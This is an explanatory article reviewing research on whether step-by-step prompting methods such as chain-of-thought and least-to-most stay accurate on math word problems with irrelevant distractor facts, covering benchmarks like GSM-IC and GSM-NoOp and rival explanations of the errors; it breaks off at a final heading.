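# Does step-by-step prompting stay reliable when a problem contains irrelevant information?

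## Step-by-step prompting and problems with an extra fact

Step-by-step prompting techniques get a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. The best known, chain-of-thought prompting, dates from 2022, when researchers at Google showed that it greatly improved scores on school mathematics problems. The written steps also seemed to show readers how the model had reached its answer. But most problems in those early tests were like exam questions, in which every fact given is needed for the solution. Outside exams, people's questions often include many irrelevant facts. It is uncertain whether the model still answers such questions correctly, and whether the written steps show when an irrelevant fact has influenced the answer.

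### One problem, several prompts

Suppose Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. How many do Elsa and Anna have together? Anna has 7, so the answer is 12. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used this problem as a worked example in their prompts in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added the sentence "Liz has 4 peaches" before the question. The answer is still 12. A statement like this, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, is a distractor. Adding it turns the clean problem into the perturbed problem. The mistake to watch for is 16, which comes from including Liz's peaches in the total.

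The simplest way to have a model solve the perturbed problem is direct answering, which most papers call standard prompting. The prompt contains a few exemplars (solved examples, here questions with only their final answers), followed by the new problem. The model replies with 12 or 16. If it replies with 16, a reader may guess that the model included the peaches in its calculation, but nothing in the output confirms this.

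Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the exemplars, adding the working between each question and its answer. In one exemplar, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution works out that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11 before it gives the answer. A model prompted with eight such exemplars continues in the same style. For the apples problem, it would write that Anna has 2 + 5 = 7, that Elsa and Anna have 5 + 7 = 12 together, and that the answer is 12. These intermediate steps are the chain. A language model produces text piece by piece, with everything already written as part of its input, so it can use the 7 when it adds Elsa's and Anna's apples. If the chain began by listing what all three people have, the model could also use the 4 from that list.

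Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9% for PaLM 540B, then Google's largest model, and from 19.7% to 63.1% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. Small models gained nothing or got worse, because they wrote steps that were fluent but made no sense. When models gave the answer first and the steps afterwards, accuracy was about the same as with direct answering. Replacing the steps with a row of dots did no better, which counts against the idea that extra computing time alone explains the gain.

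Step-by-step prompting can also work without exemplars. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user adds "Let's think step by step" after the problem and the model writes a chain. A second prompt repeats the problem and the chain, then adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model fills in the number. For the apple problem, the chain could look just like the one above, but no exemplar has shown the model what a solution should contain. The phrase raised the GSM8K accuracy of text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model of the time, from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight exemplars that included chains, accuracy was higher, at 48.7%.

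Least-to-most prompting, introduced by Zhou and colleagues, has two stages. First the model lists simpler subproblems, such as "How many apples does Anna have?" and "How many apples do Elsa and Anna have together?" Then it solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt before the next subproblem, so the model can use "Anna has 7" when it works out the total. (For GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues merged the two stages into a single pass.) Intuitively, decomposition might protect against distractors, because a good list of subproblems leaves out Liz's peaches before any arithmetic begins. But the model has to write the list itself from a text that includes the peaches, and it could start with "How many pieces of fruit does Liz have?" The full problem also stays in the prompt while the model solves each part.

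A further method replaces the prose with a program. In the version by Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, the model writes Python and an ordinary interpreter runs it. For the perturbed problem the program might be:

```
elsa_apples = 5
anna_apples = elsa_apples + 2
liz_peaches = 4
answer = elsa_apples + anna_apples
```

The third line is harmless here because nothing uses it. If the model adds `liz_peaches` to the last line, the interpreter does the arithmetic correctly but returns 16, which is wrong. Running a program prevents arithmetic errors, but it doesn't stop the model from including an irrelevant number. With code-davinci-002, Gao and colleagues measured 72.0% on GSM8K for programs and 65.6% for chain-of-thought. When they replaced a number in each problem with a much larger one, the gap widened to 61.2% against 23.1%. They then compared 25 pairs of chains, written with and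 without the large number. In 16 pairs the wording was nearly identical, so the models had mostly set the problem up in the same way and failed at the arithmetic.

Self-consistency can sit on top of any of these methods. Instead of taking one chain, the user samples several for the same problem, with some randomness in the wording, and keeps the most common final answer. If the sampled answers are a₁ to aₘ, the chosen answer is

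$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for each sampled answer equal to a and 0 otherwise. Five chains that end in 12, 16, 12, 12 and 16 yield 12. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the method on the hypothesis that correct chains tend to agree on an answer while faulty ones scatter. With 40 samples per problem it raised GSM8K accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM 540B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for code-davinci-002. A distractor puts some strain on the hypothesis, because it gives the faulty chains a common destination. If three of the five chains add the peaches, the vote goes to 16.

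### What decomposition gained before anyone added distractors

Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most prompting for problems harder than the exemplars, where they found that chain-of-thought prompting did badly. They did not design it to handle irrelevant facts. One of their tests was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". The exemplars had two or three words and the test lists had up to twelve. Another test was SCAN, a benchmark in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. All the figures below are accuracies in percent for code-davinci-002, which has since been retired.

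| Test | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, commands with long action sequences | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.87 | 62.39 |
| GSM8K, two-step problems | 76.68 | 74.53 |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.07 | 45.23 |
| GSM8K, with several tuned exemplars | 68.61 | 68.01 |
| DROP, passages not about football | 74.77 | 82.45 |
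| DROP, passages about football | 59.56 | 73.42 |

Least-to-most prompting does much better than chain-of-thought prompting where the right way to split the task is obvious, but its advantage nearly disappears on school mathematics. Its overall lead on GSM8K is 1.5 percentage points and comes from the long problems; chain-of-thought did better on two-step problems. The lead is also smaller than the variation between laboratories. Four groups ran chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K with this same model and the same eight exemplars, and scored 60.1% (Wang and colleagues), 61.18% (Zhou and colleagues), 63.1% (Wei and colleagues) and 65.6% (Gao and colleagues). When Zhou and colleagues wrote better exemplars for both methods, the lead disappeared. They also observed that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed once a person supplied the decomposition. The hard part was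 therefore finding the decomposition, which least-to-most prompting leaves to the model.

Zhou and colleagues used numerical questions from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. On the football questions, chain-of-thought scored 59.56%, below the 62.73% for direct answering. Shi and colleagues later ran the same chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts on the same model and got 67.4% and 73.4%, which narrowed the gap between the two from about 14 points to 6. On a 540-billion-parameter model, the gap was under 3 points. Least-to-most, which decomposes the problem, did better every time, but the 14-point gap probably overstates its advantage.

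Unlike GSM8K problems, DROP passages are full of facts that a given question does not need. One passage states that Catherine married Henry Killigrew in 1566 and died in 1583, and that Killigrew married again in 1590. The question was how many years after her marriage Catherine died. The chain-of-thought answer subtracted 1583 from 1590 and got 7. Least-to-most prompting first broke the problem into when she married and when she died, and got 17. Zhou and colleagues print five cases in which least-to-most succeeded and chain-of-thought failed, and they attribute three of the failures to an unrelated fact. They chose these cases for their contrast, so the count is not an estimate of how often this happens. In a random sample of 20 least-to-most failures on DROP, 13 came from a wrong answer to a subproblem and only 4 from a bad list of subproblems. In the other 3, the benchmark's own answer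 was wrong.

### Measuring what a distractor does

To test a method properly, researchers take a set of clean problems B and make several perturbed versions of each. Write P for all the perturbed problems together, P(b) for the versions of one clean problem b, s(p) for the correct answer to p, and M(p) for the method's answer. Shi and colleagues use two measures. Micro accuracy is the share of all perturbed problems that the method answers correctly:

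$$\text{micro} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\mathbf{1}[M(p)=s(p)]$$

Macro accuracy is the share of clean problems for which the method gets every perturbed version right:

$$\text{macro} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\;\prod_{p \in P(b)}\mathbf{1}[M(p)=s(p)]$$

The product is 1 only if all its terms are 1, so a single failure costs the whole problem.

Suppose a method is tested on three perturbed versions of each of two clean problems, one about Elsa's apples and one about Roger's tennis balls. It fails only on the apple version that mentions Liz's peaches and the tennis ball version that gives the price of a racket. Its micro accuracy is 67% because it answered four of the six versions correctly, but its macro accuracy is zero because it failed a version of each problem. If both failures had been on the apple problem, micro accuracy would still be 67%, but macro accuracy would be 50%.

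On GSM-IC, the benchmark of perturbed school problems that Shi and colleagues built, chain-of-thought prompting with code-davinci-002 had a micro accuracy of 72.4% and a macro accuracy of 6.0%. Part of this gap arises because macro accuracy counts a problem as solved only if every perturbed version is answered correctly. The test sample had 40 perturbed versions per clean problem on average, and a method with an independent 98% chance on each version would get all 40 right only about 45% of the time. Low macro accuracy means that nearly every problem has at least one distractor that leads to a wrong answer, but the method may still handle most distractors correctly.

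Neither measure separates distraction from plain inability, since a method that cannot solve the clean problem will usually fail the perturbed one too. Hence normalized accuracy, which divides by the same method's accuracy on the clean problems:

$$\text{normalized} = \frac{\text{accuracy on perturbed problems}}{\text{accuracy on clean problems}}$$

If the method above solves both clean problems, its normalized micro accuracy is 0.67 / 1, or 67%. A weaker method that solves one of the two clean problems and three of the six perturbed ones scores 0.5 / 0.5, or 100%, because distractors don't lower its overall accuracy. It still gets half the problems wrong, so normalized accuracy is best read alongside raw accuracy.

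### Chains that nobody asked for

Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of reasoning before answering without being prompted, so asking them for steps adds little. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly on 198 graduate-level science questions. Average performance rose by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, while responses took 20 to 80% longer.

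Exemplars can even lower accuracy. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested small models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics, scored 83.8% when given only the problem and at most 74.2% with human-written exemplars. Exemplars did help a general-purpose Llama model of similar size, raising its score from 67.3% to about 80%. Mathstral's score without exemplars was also higher than the 56.9% that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had needed eight exemplars to reach.

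With or without a step-by-step prompt, the output has an answer and a chain of reasoning steps, which can be judged in three separate ways. The answer is correct if it matches the true solution. The chain is valid if its steps follow from the problem and from one another and lead to the conclusion. The chain is faithful if it reports the considerations that actually produced the answer, a property studied in its own line of research.

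A model can reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. In one problem that Wei and colleagues print, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model worked out that each third was 12 penguins and then gave 12 as the number left. That is correct, but only because the remaining third is the same size; the chain never subtracts the penguins that left. On GSM8K, only one or two of the 50 correct answers they checked were lucky in this way (their main text and appendix differ). Of 50 wrong answers, though, 46% came with a chain that was almost right, with only a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step.

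Reading the chain was enough to settle those cases. Faithfulness, or whether the chain reflects how the model reached its answer, is harder to judge. Wei and colleagues wrote only that a chain suggests how a model "might have arrived at a particular answer". The apple problem has appeared in published prompts since 2022, so a model could have memorized the answer, 12. It could then write a valid chain, 2 + 5 = 7 and 5 + 7 = 12, without having used it to get the answer.

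## Three views of why extra facts cause errors

It is hard to explain why a model adds Liz's peaches to the total when the question is only about apples. The model may be imitating solutions from its training data, where almost every number was used. It may be treating every stated fact as relevant, as people usually do when they read a question. Or it may be able to calculate but be bad at choosing which numbers to use.

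### Imitating solved problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) argued for the imitation view. They created GSM-NoOp, a set of school math problems with added statements that seem relevant but require no operation. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average", and the model must say how many kiwis he has. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

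Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a *novel* goal, which separates it from recalling a solution or copying steps seen before. A solver that understood the kiwi problem would see that size does not affect the count, even if it had never seen such a remark in a problem. The models turned the remark into a subtraction instead. They also tended to multiply whenever a problem mentioned a discount, regardless of context. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that similar wording in the training problems did call for those operations, and that those problems contained only the information needed to solve them. They hypothesize that models probably reproduce reasoning steps from their training data, though they allow that the matching can involve abstract patterns of steps as well as memorized wording.

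They also drew support from a different experiment, in which they changed only the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems and saw accuracy fall in most models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models and allowed for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and correcting for that removed the effect in four of them. Długosz and colleagues did not examine irrelevant statements, so their results weaken part of the evidence for the kiwi argument but do not refute it.

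The definition also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Whether a problem is novel depends on what the model saw in training, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most models. If a model ignores the small kiwis, a defender of the imitation view can always reply that its training data must have included similar remarks.

### Reading the question as people would

The rival account begins with ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers follow certain maxims, among them to be relevant and to give neither too little information nor too much. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later argued that listeners presume a remark is relevant enough to repay the effort of processing it. (*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) sets out both principles.)

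A blog post, *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), applied this to the kiwis. If a well-meaning friend asks the question in conversation and mentions that five kiwis are small, the listener assumes that their size matters. Perhaps a kiwi has to reach a certain size to count, in which case the answer is 185. Models learn from text written for human readers, so they would be expected to pick up the same assumption. People answer 190 partly because years of school tests have taught them that such questions follow their own rules. On this view, 185 is a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question, even though only 190 is marked correct.

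The post's author then told a free version of ChatGPT that the question came from an intelligence test, and that such tests can include irrelevant information meant to mislead. The model answered 190 and called the remark about size irrelevant. This was a single exchange with no unwarned run for comparison, and the warning nearly gives away the answer. A better check is to remove the ambiguous statements and see whether accuracy still falls. A 2026 rerun of GSM-NoOp did roughly this, and the accuracy loss almost disappeared in the models tested.

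The account fits some distractors much better than others. A cooperative reader would not count Liz's peaches as apples belonging to Elsa and Anna. Shi and colleagues also added a character's shoe size to a problem about fairground tickets. A listener might wonder why anyone would mention it, but would have no sensible way to use it in the sum. When models lose accuracy on statements like that, there must be another explanation.

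### Choosing facts as a separate skill

Shi and colleagues attribute the errors to difficulty identifying relevant information. When an exam problem contains only useful facts, its writer has already selected them, so a high score on such problems shows that a model can calculate with the facts it is given, but not that it can pick out the relevant ones. Shi and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults. Few people would conclude from these studies that those children and adults cannot reason.

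If selection is a separate skill, it should be separately measurable. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built problems from graphs in which each quantity is a point and each dependency is an arrow. Distractors are points off the path to the answer. One score measures whether the reasoning chain used the required quantities and no others, and a stricter one also requires correct arithmetic. Selection and arithmetic were only partly separable. Yang and colleagues trained one model only on clean problems and another on problems with distractors. On problems with distractors, the first model made more arithmetic errors than the second, even after choosing the right quantities.

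Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, blame the form of the output. Prose chains and programs have no set place for marking a quantity as irrelevant, so distractors can enter the calculation "without the model ever committing to their relevance". Their method has the model write a graph and label each quantity as a distractor or not. An interpreter then computes the answer from only the quantities it depends on. In the apple problem, Liz's peaches would be labelled a distractor and have no arrow leading to the total. Models trained to write these graphs did better on perturbed problems than the same models writing ordinary chains, even though the training problems had no added distractors. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *GSM-Noise*, similarly argue that models lack a refining step to filter out irrelevant details before the reasoning begins.

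*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) found that distractors did the most damage when they overlapped with the information needed for the answer. The experiments kept each problem fixed and changed only its presentation, adding whole other problems as distractors. Accuracy fell quickly in analogy tasks, where every distractor suggested a rival rule. In tasks where the names in the question identified the right statements, distractors that closely resembled the target did no extra harm. This supports the idea that the difficulty lies in telling facts apart. Selection is not the only weakness, though, because shuffling the sentences of mathematics problems did more damage than adding a moderate number of distractors.

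Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math*, looked for the cause of the failure inside Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. They describe the model as working in four stages: it strips away the story, plans the operations, fills in the numbers and computes. They took problems that the model got wrong with a distractor but right with a harmless remark containing the same number. They then copied the model's internal activity on the harmless version into its processing of the distractor version. In the early layers, this shifted the model fully to the right answer. By layer 36 of 80, where the plan was already in place, it had almost no effect. Qu and Gomes conclude that the distractor corrupts the plan, and that a model can have an orderly solving process and still have this weakness.

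That is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the kiwi mistake that models have no solving process at all, but it does less to explain why the plan goes wrong. A model could retrieve its plan by matching the problem to old ones. A model could also plan a subtraction because it thought the small kiwis shouldn't count. Qu and Gomes chose their distractors partly for being plausible, so some may be ambiguous.

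### What each view predicts

Few of these predictions appear in the papers in so many words. Most follow from the premises.

| | Imitation | Sensible reading | Separate skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Little help: the model imitates the list of subproblems too | Little help: the list follows the same reading | Helps if the list leaves the fact out |
| Longer chains | No reliable help | Help if the model considers both readings | Help if the model uses them to sort the facts |
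| Exemplars containing distractors | Help only with very similar distractors | Help a lot, by showing that some facts are irrelevant | Help, by showing how to leave a fact out |
| Stronger models | Still fail on unfamiliar distractors | Fail only on ambiguous problems | Improve if training has taught them to select |

Under decomposition, a model that interprets the problem as excluding small kiwis could write the subproblem "How many full-sized kiwis did Oliver pick on Sunday?" and solve it correctly. Its final answer would still depend on that disputed interpretation. Decomposition should prevent errors only when they occur because the model starts calculating before it has worked out which facts matter.

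The imitation and separate-skill views disagree most directly about exemplars. Shi and colleagues found that exemplars containing distractors helped the models of 2022. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that prompting cannot fix the underlying problem, because exemplars did not recover the lost performance on GSM-NoOp in the 2024 models they examined most closely. They make the same claim about fine-tuning, meaning further training on such problems. Yet they also report that some weaker models did much better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem, a result they call notable and leave unexplained. Some improvement is compatible with the imitation view, but improvement that carries over to distractors unlike any in the exemplars would count against it.

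It is harder to determine whether a model errs because it sensibly assumes that every stated fact matters or because it lacks the skill to ignore irrelevant ones. A warning about irrelevant facts could help in either case, since it corrects the assumption and may also prompt the model to check each fact. A cleaner test gives no warning and adds statements with no possible bearing on the answer. If the assumption is the only cause of the errors, accuracy should barely fall on this test.

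Evidence on stronger models is mixed and partly old. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested Llama 2, a model family from 2023. On simple problems with distractors, larger models were not consistently better. On complex ones, only the smallest model clearly got worse as the share of perturbed exemplars rose. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 14 ways. They describe model reasoning as overfit to standard formatting. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 55% of their accuracy on average, but frontier models were resilient. The imitation view does not easily explain that resilience unless the frontier models had trained on similarly altered problems, which outsiders can't check.

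### Whether the chain is evidence

There is a separate dispute over how to interpret the model's written steps. In the kiwi problem, o1-mini wrote that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average and that "we need to subtract them". Mirzadeh and colleagues see such a step as blind conversion of words into an operation. Someone who thinks subtraction is a sensible reading of the problem can take the same sentence as a statement of that reading. The written steps include no reason for the subtraction, so they are consistent with both explanations.

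Both readings also assume that the sentence reports how the model reached 185. Yang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they use a chain to judge which facts distracted a model. Al Nazi and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that written steps do not reliably indicate the underlying computation. If they are right, the peaches may have affected the answer even if the chain never mentions them or dismisses them as irrelevant. Each of the three explanations of the error is compatible with either view of the written steps.

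The disagreements come down to these questions:

1. Does breaking a problem into subproblems keep an irrelevant fact out of the answer?
2. Are the test problems fair, or do some of the added facts have a reasonable use?
3. How does an irrelevant number get from the problem into the written solution?
4. Does longer reasoning help a model leave that number out?
5. Which repairs work, and do they still work on unfamiliar distractors?
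6. Does the chain report what produced the answer?
7. How can a tester find out whether an answer depends on an irrelevant quantity?

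## Does breaking a problem into subproblems protect the answer?

In 2023, decomposition appeared to protect the answer at least partly. Shi and colleagues compared least-to-most prompting on GSM-IC with chain-of-thought, program and zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, and judged least-to-most to be generally the most robust. But it led on both micro and macro accuracy for only one of the two OpenAI models they tested. OpenAI has since retired both models, so these results are now of historical interest, and the few later comparisons have produced conflicting results.

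### What a list of subproblems can keep out

In one GSM-IC problem, Lucy has 65 dollars in the bank, deposits 15 and withdraws 4, which leaves 76. The irrelevant detail is that her mother's monthly rent is 10 dollars. With least-to-most prompting, the model first listed three subproblems, none of them about rent: how much Lucy deposited, how much she withdrew, and how much she has in the bank.

Decomposition seemed to offer this protection. The list of subproblems also stays in the model's input, so each later step has a stated target, whereas in an ordinary chain of thought any sentence with a number in it can lead the model to perform another operation.

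Breaking the problem into subproblems didn't protect the answer in Lucy's case. At the last subproblem the model wrote 65 + 15 − 4 − 10 = 66, the same wrong answer that chain-of-thought and the program gave. The list of subproblems was sound, but the rent was still in the prompt when the model did the sum. Shi and colleagues ran least-to-most prompting in a single pass, as Zhou and colleagues had done for GSM8K. Their prompt differed from the chain-of-thought prompt only in that it opened with "Let's break down this problem" and its exemplar's solution began with two subproblems, so the GSM-IC comparison measures the effect of writing a list first.

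A bad list of subproblems can do more harm than no list, because later steps use the earlier answers and carry an early mistake forward. In another printed example, about the cost of soap, the model took its first subproblem from the irrelevant information and built the rest of the solution on it.

A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a solution takes k steps and each is right with probability q in an ordinary chain. Writing a list raises that probability to r, but the list itself is bad with probability e, and a bad list always leads to a wrong answer. If errors are independent, decomposition helps only when

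$$(1-e)\,r^k > q^k.$$

For a three-step problem with q = 0.92 and r = 0.96, the ordinary chain is right 78% of the time, and a solution with a good list is right 88% of the time. The advantage disappears if more than about 12% of the lists are bad. With six steps, that threshold rises to about 22%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that decomposition should help most on long problems, provided the model can still write a good list for them.

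### The 100 problems and their distractors

Shi and colleagues took 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training set and chose 100 that at least one of their methods could solve. Sixty need two steps and the rest three to seven. This selection made the clean problems easy. Chain-of-thought prompting with one exemplar solved 95% of them, compared with 60.3% of the GSM8K development set.

To each problem they added one sentence just before the question, built from a template with blanks for a name and a number. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4. The added sentence varied in three ways:

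- **Topic.** It could be close to the story ("Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day") or have nothing to do with it (a shoe size).
- **Name.** It could be about someone connected to a character, such as Jeanne's father or neighbor, or about an unrelated Ada or Jack.
- **Number.** It could be within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range.

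Each problem had four templates on its topic and four off it, with ten names and eight numbers to fill the blanks. That allows up to 640 versions of a problem. The full benchmark has 58,052 versions in total, presumably because some templates lack a blank for the name or the number. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and left the solution unchanged. If a new sentence made the question ambiguous, they reworded the question. For instance, when a problem about Kim's cherry saplings also mentioned Kim's mother, they changed "she" in the question to "Kim".

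To save money, the researchers tested a random sample of 4,000 versions, which covered all 100 problems. They used code-davinci-002 for most experiments and also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. The exemplar was the problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples, without the peaches. For the main results, the model gave one answer per problem, choosing the most probable next piece of text at each step.

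### The ranking on code-davinci-002

All figures are percentages. The normalized column is for micro accuracy.

| Method | Clean | Micro | Normalized | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 6.0 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 82.4 | 18.0 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 44.0 | 29.0 | 65.9 | 1.0 |

Breaking problems into subproblems reduced the damage from irrelevant information on this model but did not come close to preventing it. Least-to-most prompting solved one fewer clean problem than chain-of-thought but scored 5 points higher on the perturbed ones. It got every tested version right for 18 of the 100 problems, three times as many as chain-of-thought. It also stayed ahead when Shi and colleagues added a warning, put a distractor in the exemplar or sampled repeatedly. Adding a single irrelevant sentence still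 cut its accuracy by over a sixth. Program prompts did much worse than either method.

Any extra sentence might have caused some of the loss. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one method had solved, and a harmless change may have been enough to undo some of those successes. GSM-IC has no versions with a neutral sentence added, so it can't be used to check this, but Qu and Gomes included such versions in their 2026 tests. A harmless remark without digits made no statistically detectable difference, so extra text alone wasn't the problem in those tests. A harmless remark with digits lowered scores by 6.7 points under direct answering and 5.2 with chain-of-thought, while their distractors lowered scores by roughly 10 points under either prompt.

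The results by distractor type give some support to the idea that a list filters out facts. Each pair of rows below compares two settings of one factor, again using micro accuracy for code-davinci-002.

| Distractor | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the problem's topic | 63.1 | 70.8 | 44.1 |
| Off topic | 80.7 | 83.4 | 63.5 |
| Name connected to a character | 68.3 | 77.0 | 50.7 |
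| Unconnected name | 76.6 | 78.2 | 58.4 |
| Number of similar size | 70.2 | 77.2 | 54.3 |
| Number of very different size | 74.6 | 77.8 | 54.5 |

The distractor's topic mattered most for every method. Its names and numbers noticeably affected chain-of-thought but hardly affected least-to-most. As a result, least-to-most's lead over chain-of-thought was largest when the distractor was easiest to confuse with the real facts. The lead was 8.7 points when the distractor was about a character's relative or neighbor, but only 1.6 when it was about a stranger. This would make sense if a subproblem such as "How many tickets does Jeanne have?" helped the model distinguish Jeanne from her neighbor. With text-davinci-003, however, the lead was 6.9 points for relatives and neighbors and 8.7 for strangers, so the pattern didn't hold even for the other model in the same study.

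The number of steps also mattered. On two-step problems, chain-of-thought scored 73.5% and least-to-most scored 74.9%. On longer problems, chain-of-thought fell to 70.8% and least-to-most rose to 81.5%. Chain-of-thought and program prompts dropped sharply on problems with four or more steps, while least-to-most stayed fairly steady.

This matches the rough calculation above, but part of the lead on long problems has a simpler explanation. Zhou and colleagues had found least-to-most ahead on long GSM8K problems that contained no added distractors. Shi and colleagues don't report accuracy without distractors by number of steps, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from resisting distraction and how much from handling long problems better in general. The choice of exemplar also mattered. A chain-of-thought prompt with four exemplars scored 78.0% on the two-step problems, above the one-exemplar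 least-to-most prompt, but only 69.4% on the longer ones.

The 4,000 answers also come from only 100 problems, and those to versions of the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, so a 5-point lead is less certain than it would be with 4,000 separate problems.

### A second model and a split result

On text-davinci-003 the two measures disagree about which method is better.

| Method | Clean | Micro | Normalized | Macro |
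|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 80.0 | 68.4 | 85.4 | 9.0 |
| Least-to-most | 81.0 | 76.3 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

Least-to-most prompting produced correct answers to many more of the perturbed problems, and by normalized accuracy, the irrelevant information barely affected it. But it was fully reliable on fewer problems.

The 5% macro figure for least-to-most may be a misprint. Shi and colleagues also report 5.0% for two-step problems and 0.0% for longer ones. That means 3 of the 60 two-step problems and none of the other 40, or 3% overall. Either way, a gap of four to six problems out of 100 could easily be chance.

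The breakdown by distractor type makes chance a much less likely explanation. Among versions with an off-topic sentence, chain-of-thought got every version right for 36 problems, compared with 7 for least-to-most. But chain-of-thought had lower micro accuracy, the share of individual versions answered correctly, at 72.9% against 76.9%.

Least-to-most prompting can have higher overall accuracy than chain-of-thought and still answer every version correctly for fewer problems, because its errors are spread over more problems. Chain-of-thought answered every version correctly for 36 of the 100 problems. If each problem has about the same number of off-topic versions, it must have got about 58% of the versions right on the other 64 to reach 72.9% overall. Least-to-most answered every version correctly for only 7 problems, but must have got about 75% right on the other 93.

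Shi and colleagues point to distractors that name someone connected to a character, which left least-to-most with a macro accuracy of zero on problems of more than two steps. These distractors can't be the only cause, because even with unconnected names, least-to-most was fully reliable on 9.1% of problems and chain-of-thought on 20.2%. The added sentence may have occasionally changed the list of subproblems, or an answer to one of them, in ways that had little to do with the problem itself, but this can't be tested with the published results.

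For someone asking one question that contains one stray fact, the method with higher micro accuracy is more likely to give a correct answer. Macro accuracy matters more if the answer has to stay the same whichever stray fact appears, as it might when other people write the input. On text-davinci-003, one prompt had the higher micro accuracy and another had the higher macro accuracy, so the better choice would have depended on the use.

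### Irrelevant facts in football reports

The distractors in GSM-IC come from templates, and real text is messier, so Shi and colleagues also used the football passages in DROP. Each passage describes a whole game, but answering a question usually requires only two or three of its numbers.

The 6-point lead of least-to-most with code-davinci-002 shrank to 2 points with text-davinci-003 (70.2% against 68.2%). Least-to-most led with both models, but these passages have no versions without the irrelevant text, so we can't tell from the figures how much of any error rate comes from that text. Zhou and colleagues thought least-to-most did well on DROP because most DROP questions are trivial to decompose.

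Least-to-most prompting also had more examples than chain-of-thought prompting, which may explain some of its lead. Shi and colleagues reused the prompts that Zhou and colleagues had written for football questions. The chain-of-thought prompt had three examples, while least-to-most had six showing how to break down a question and three more showing how to answer the parts.

One football example also shows how hard it can be to say which facts are irrelevant. The question is how many yards the shortest touchdown run and the longest touchdown pass add up to. The least-to-most solution correctly splits this into the run and the pass. It then lists touchdown runs of 27, 9 and 11 yards and adds the 9 to the 12-yard pass to get 21. But the 9 yards came from a fumble return, which football statistics don't count as a run. By that rule the answer is 11 + 12 = 23. The subproblem was right, but the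 solution used a doubtful number to answer it. Zhou and colleagues found that this was also the more common kind of failure in the sample of DROP errors they checked.

Zhou and colleagues also mention that a prompt showing how to decompose school mathematics problems does not help a model decompose a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Each kind of question needs its own examples of decomposition. A person asking an everyday question that contains stray facts is unlikely to have suitable examples.

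### Later tests with the same aim

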